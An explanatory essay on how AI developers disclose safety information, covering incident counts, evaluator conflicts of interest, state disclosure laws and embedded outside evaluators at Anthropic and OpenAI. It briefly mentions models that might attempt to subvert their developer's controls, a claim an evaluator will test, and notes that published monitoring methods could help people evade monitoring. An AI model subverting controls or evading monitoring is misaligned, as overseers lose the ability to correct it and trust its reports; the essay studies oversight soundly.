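People who admit to using AI are trusted less than those who keep quiet about it, and a developer that publishes its problems might lose trust in the same way. In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each set out an argument that the opposite should happen. Suppose five developers deserve safety scores of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and each can either prove its score or stay silent.

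1. If readers assume that a silent developer is average, they give it a 3, so the developers with 4 and 5 gain by publishing.
2. The average among the silent ones is now 2, so the developer with 3 publishes too.
3. That leaves an average of 1.5, so the developer with 2 publishes, and everyone can work out that the last one scored 1.

The argument works only if readers treat silence as bad news. *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports a laboratory game in which players who knew a score often hid it when it was low, and the players guessing the score were not suspicious enough of silence. Members of the public may well make the same mistake about developers, since few could name the companies that have not published a safety report, whereas a regulator has a list of them. An honest developer should therefore lose less trust with regulators and evaluators than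 with the public, but that prediction is untested.

The argument also holds only if developers can prove their scores, and an incident count is not a score they can prove. Suppose two developers each have ten similar incidents in a year. One monitors its models closely and catches eight, while the other catches two. If both report honestly, the careful developer looks four times as dangerous. California's 15-day reporting period starts when the developer discovers the incident, so a developer that monitors less closely has less to report. Readers can't interpret a developer's incident count without knowing how it searches for incidents.

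Anonymised statistics protect careful developers from this misreading, but they also leave customers unable to tell which developers to reward and which to avoid. The named card in the restaurant window was meant to give customers that information. Publishing each developer's monitoring methods next to its incident count would be fairer, although the details might help people evade the monitoring.

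According to SB 53's findings, the major developers already published frameworks voluntarily, but not all reported consistently or in enough detail. Requiring disclosure addresses part of this problem, as it does for labels, by putting the large developers under the same duty.

### Who checked the work, and who paid them

Readers of AI-assisted news responded better to an explanation that mentioned human review than to a bare label. The nearest equivalent for an AI developer is a statement about outside evaluators, which SB 53 requires. This is only an analogy. Also, "third parties tested this model" could describe an afternoon of testing or several months.

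A recent case shows how a thorough check can identify a more informative way to word a disclosure. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company added in a private version that it seemed plausible the overall speedup did exceed two. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, read both versions. Using figures from the private one, it calculated that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and it suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

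In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in July was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Readers of the public report alone could not have reached that second conclusion with the same confidence. Outside review can also change the disclosure. After discussing an earlier risk report, METR (2026) expected Anthropic to update the public version in line with its review.

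An evaluator's opinion is worth less if the developer can influence it, and the usual remedy is to disclose any conflict of interest. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) found a serious problem with that remedy in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*. They had 147 students play a game in which some estimated the value of coins in jars after a brief look from a distance. Others examined the jars closely and gave them advice. Some advisers earned more when the estimate was accurate, and others when it was high. The average results were roughly these:

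| How the adviser earned more | Advice | Final estimate |
|---|---:|---:|
| **Accurate estimates** | $16.50 | $14 |
| **High estimates, not disclosed** | $20 | $17 |
| **High estimates, disclosed** | $24 | $18 |

Disclosure made the advisers exaggerate by about $4 more. The estimators discounted the advice, but not by enough, so their estimates were higher than if they had known nothing about the conflict. Advisers may have felt free to exaggerate once they had warned the estimators, or may have tried to make up for the discount they expected.

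Anthropic has disclosed a conflict of this kind. It is paying the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it, and has acknowledged that pooled or government funding would be better (Stanciuc 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*). Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. The admission is to Anthropic's credit, but it does not make Accenture less dependent on its client.

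The coin experiment cannot show that Accenture will be lenient with Anthropic. The students played anonymously for small sums, while professional evaluators have reputations to lose and other evaluators may contradict them. In *Nothing to Declare*, Sah and Loewenstein (2014) also found that requiring disclosure led more advisers to avoid conflicts of interest when they could. That favours rules that remove conflicts, with disclosure as a supplement. Illinois forbids auditors and developers to have a financial interest in each other and forbids payment that depends on the result, but an auditor who hopes to be rehired still has a reason to be lenient.

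### Detail and common formats

For news, a short account of what AI and the journalist each did worked better than a label alone, while one small experiment found that a long disclosure could lower trust. That experiment is weak evidence about safety reports, because a regulator cannot check a risk assessment from one sentence, and someone paid to read 200 pages will not give up as quickly as someone reading a lifestyle article.

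Busy experts can still miss the important part of a long disclosure. Loewenstein and colleagues recommend simpler, standardised disclosures, and it seems sensible to give the public a short summary and specialists the evidence behind it. Illinois partly does this by requiring developers to provide their summaries in a machine-readable format, which should make them easier to compare.

The precision of a safety disclosure's claims may matter more than its length. *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), from the safety research group Apollo Research, proposes that evaluators verify or falsify specific claims a developer makes. One of the four claims Apollo will assess at OpenAI is that models have not attempted to subvert their developer's controls during internal use. An evaluator could find a counterexample to that claim, but not to a statement as vague as "we take safety seriously".

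The state laws do little to encourage such precision. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, SB 53 sets no particular standards for the disclosures. New York's governor wanted frameworks with "standardized criteria", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), but Wiley reports that the final act uses the same language for frameworks as California's. Developers must therefore cover the same topics, but they don't have to use the same tests or mean the same thing by "high risk". New York and Illinois can also fine developers for breaking their own frameworks, so developers take less risk if they make vague promises instead of exact ones.

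A shared set of tests would help more than a shared list of headings. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* came closer, because one team assessed the risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI over the same four weeks. The restaurant grades also used a common scale, but a single letter would be a poor summary of an AI model, because a model might be safe against one kind of misuse but not another. Developers would also have a strong incentive to train for whatever decided the grade.

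### Evaluators who can check the claims

Most readers of a safety report have to take its evidence on trust. Since autumn 2026, two developers have given outside evaluators a chance to see more than the published evidence. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR was getting employee-like access. Anthropic's reason is that it cannot publish information that could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. Six METR staff work in its offices. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reported that they can publish their conclusions without an Anthropic veto, although EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) adds that the company can require some redactions.

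In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Their terms differ. A team of six from Apollo will spend four months inside OpenAI, according to Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot for which the nonprofit is taking no payment. Transluce will see at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but cannot publish results about it. Transluce describes its access as "not comparable" to an employee's.

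OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised employee-like access in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, the founder of another safety research group, who objected that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more staff and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Under the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently, but Apollo can disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something.

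These evaluators are much better placed than newspaper readers to judge what a disclosure leaves out, but the public still has to trust the evaluators. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Most of the team thought that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. Outsiders cannot fully check why the team settled on two, and METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

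METR at least marked where redactions mattered to its conclusions. Transluce will go further by reporting which requests for access OpenAI declined and how this affected its findings. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) points out that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. A list of refused requests would be worth including in such a standard, because it shows readers what evaluators asked to see but could not.

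Readers might trust an evaluator who admits to missing evidence less than one who says nothing about it. Researchers could test this by giving business customers and journalists the same safety report in three versions: without an outside review, with a favourable review, and with the same review plus an account of what the evaluators could not see. They should also vary how much evidence was missing. If readers trusted the review less when it disclosed even trivial gaps, developers and evaluators would have a reason not to disclose important ones.
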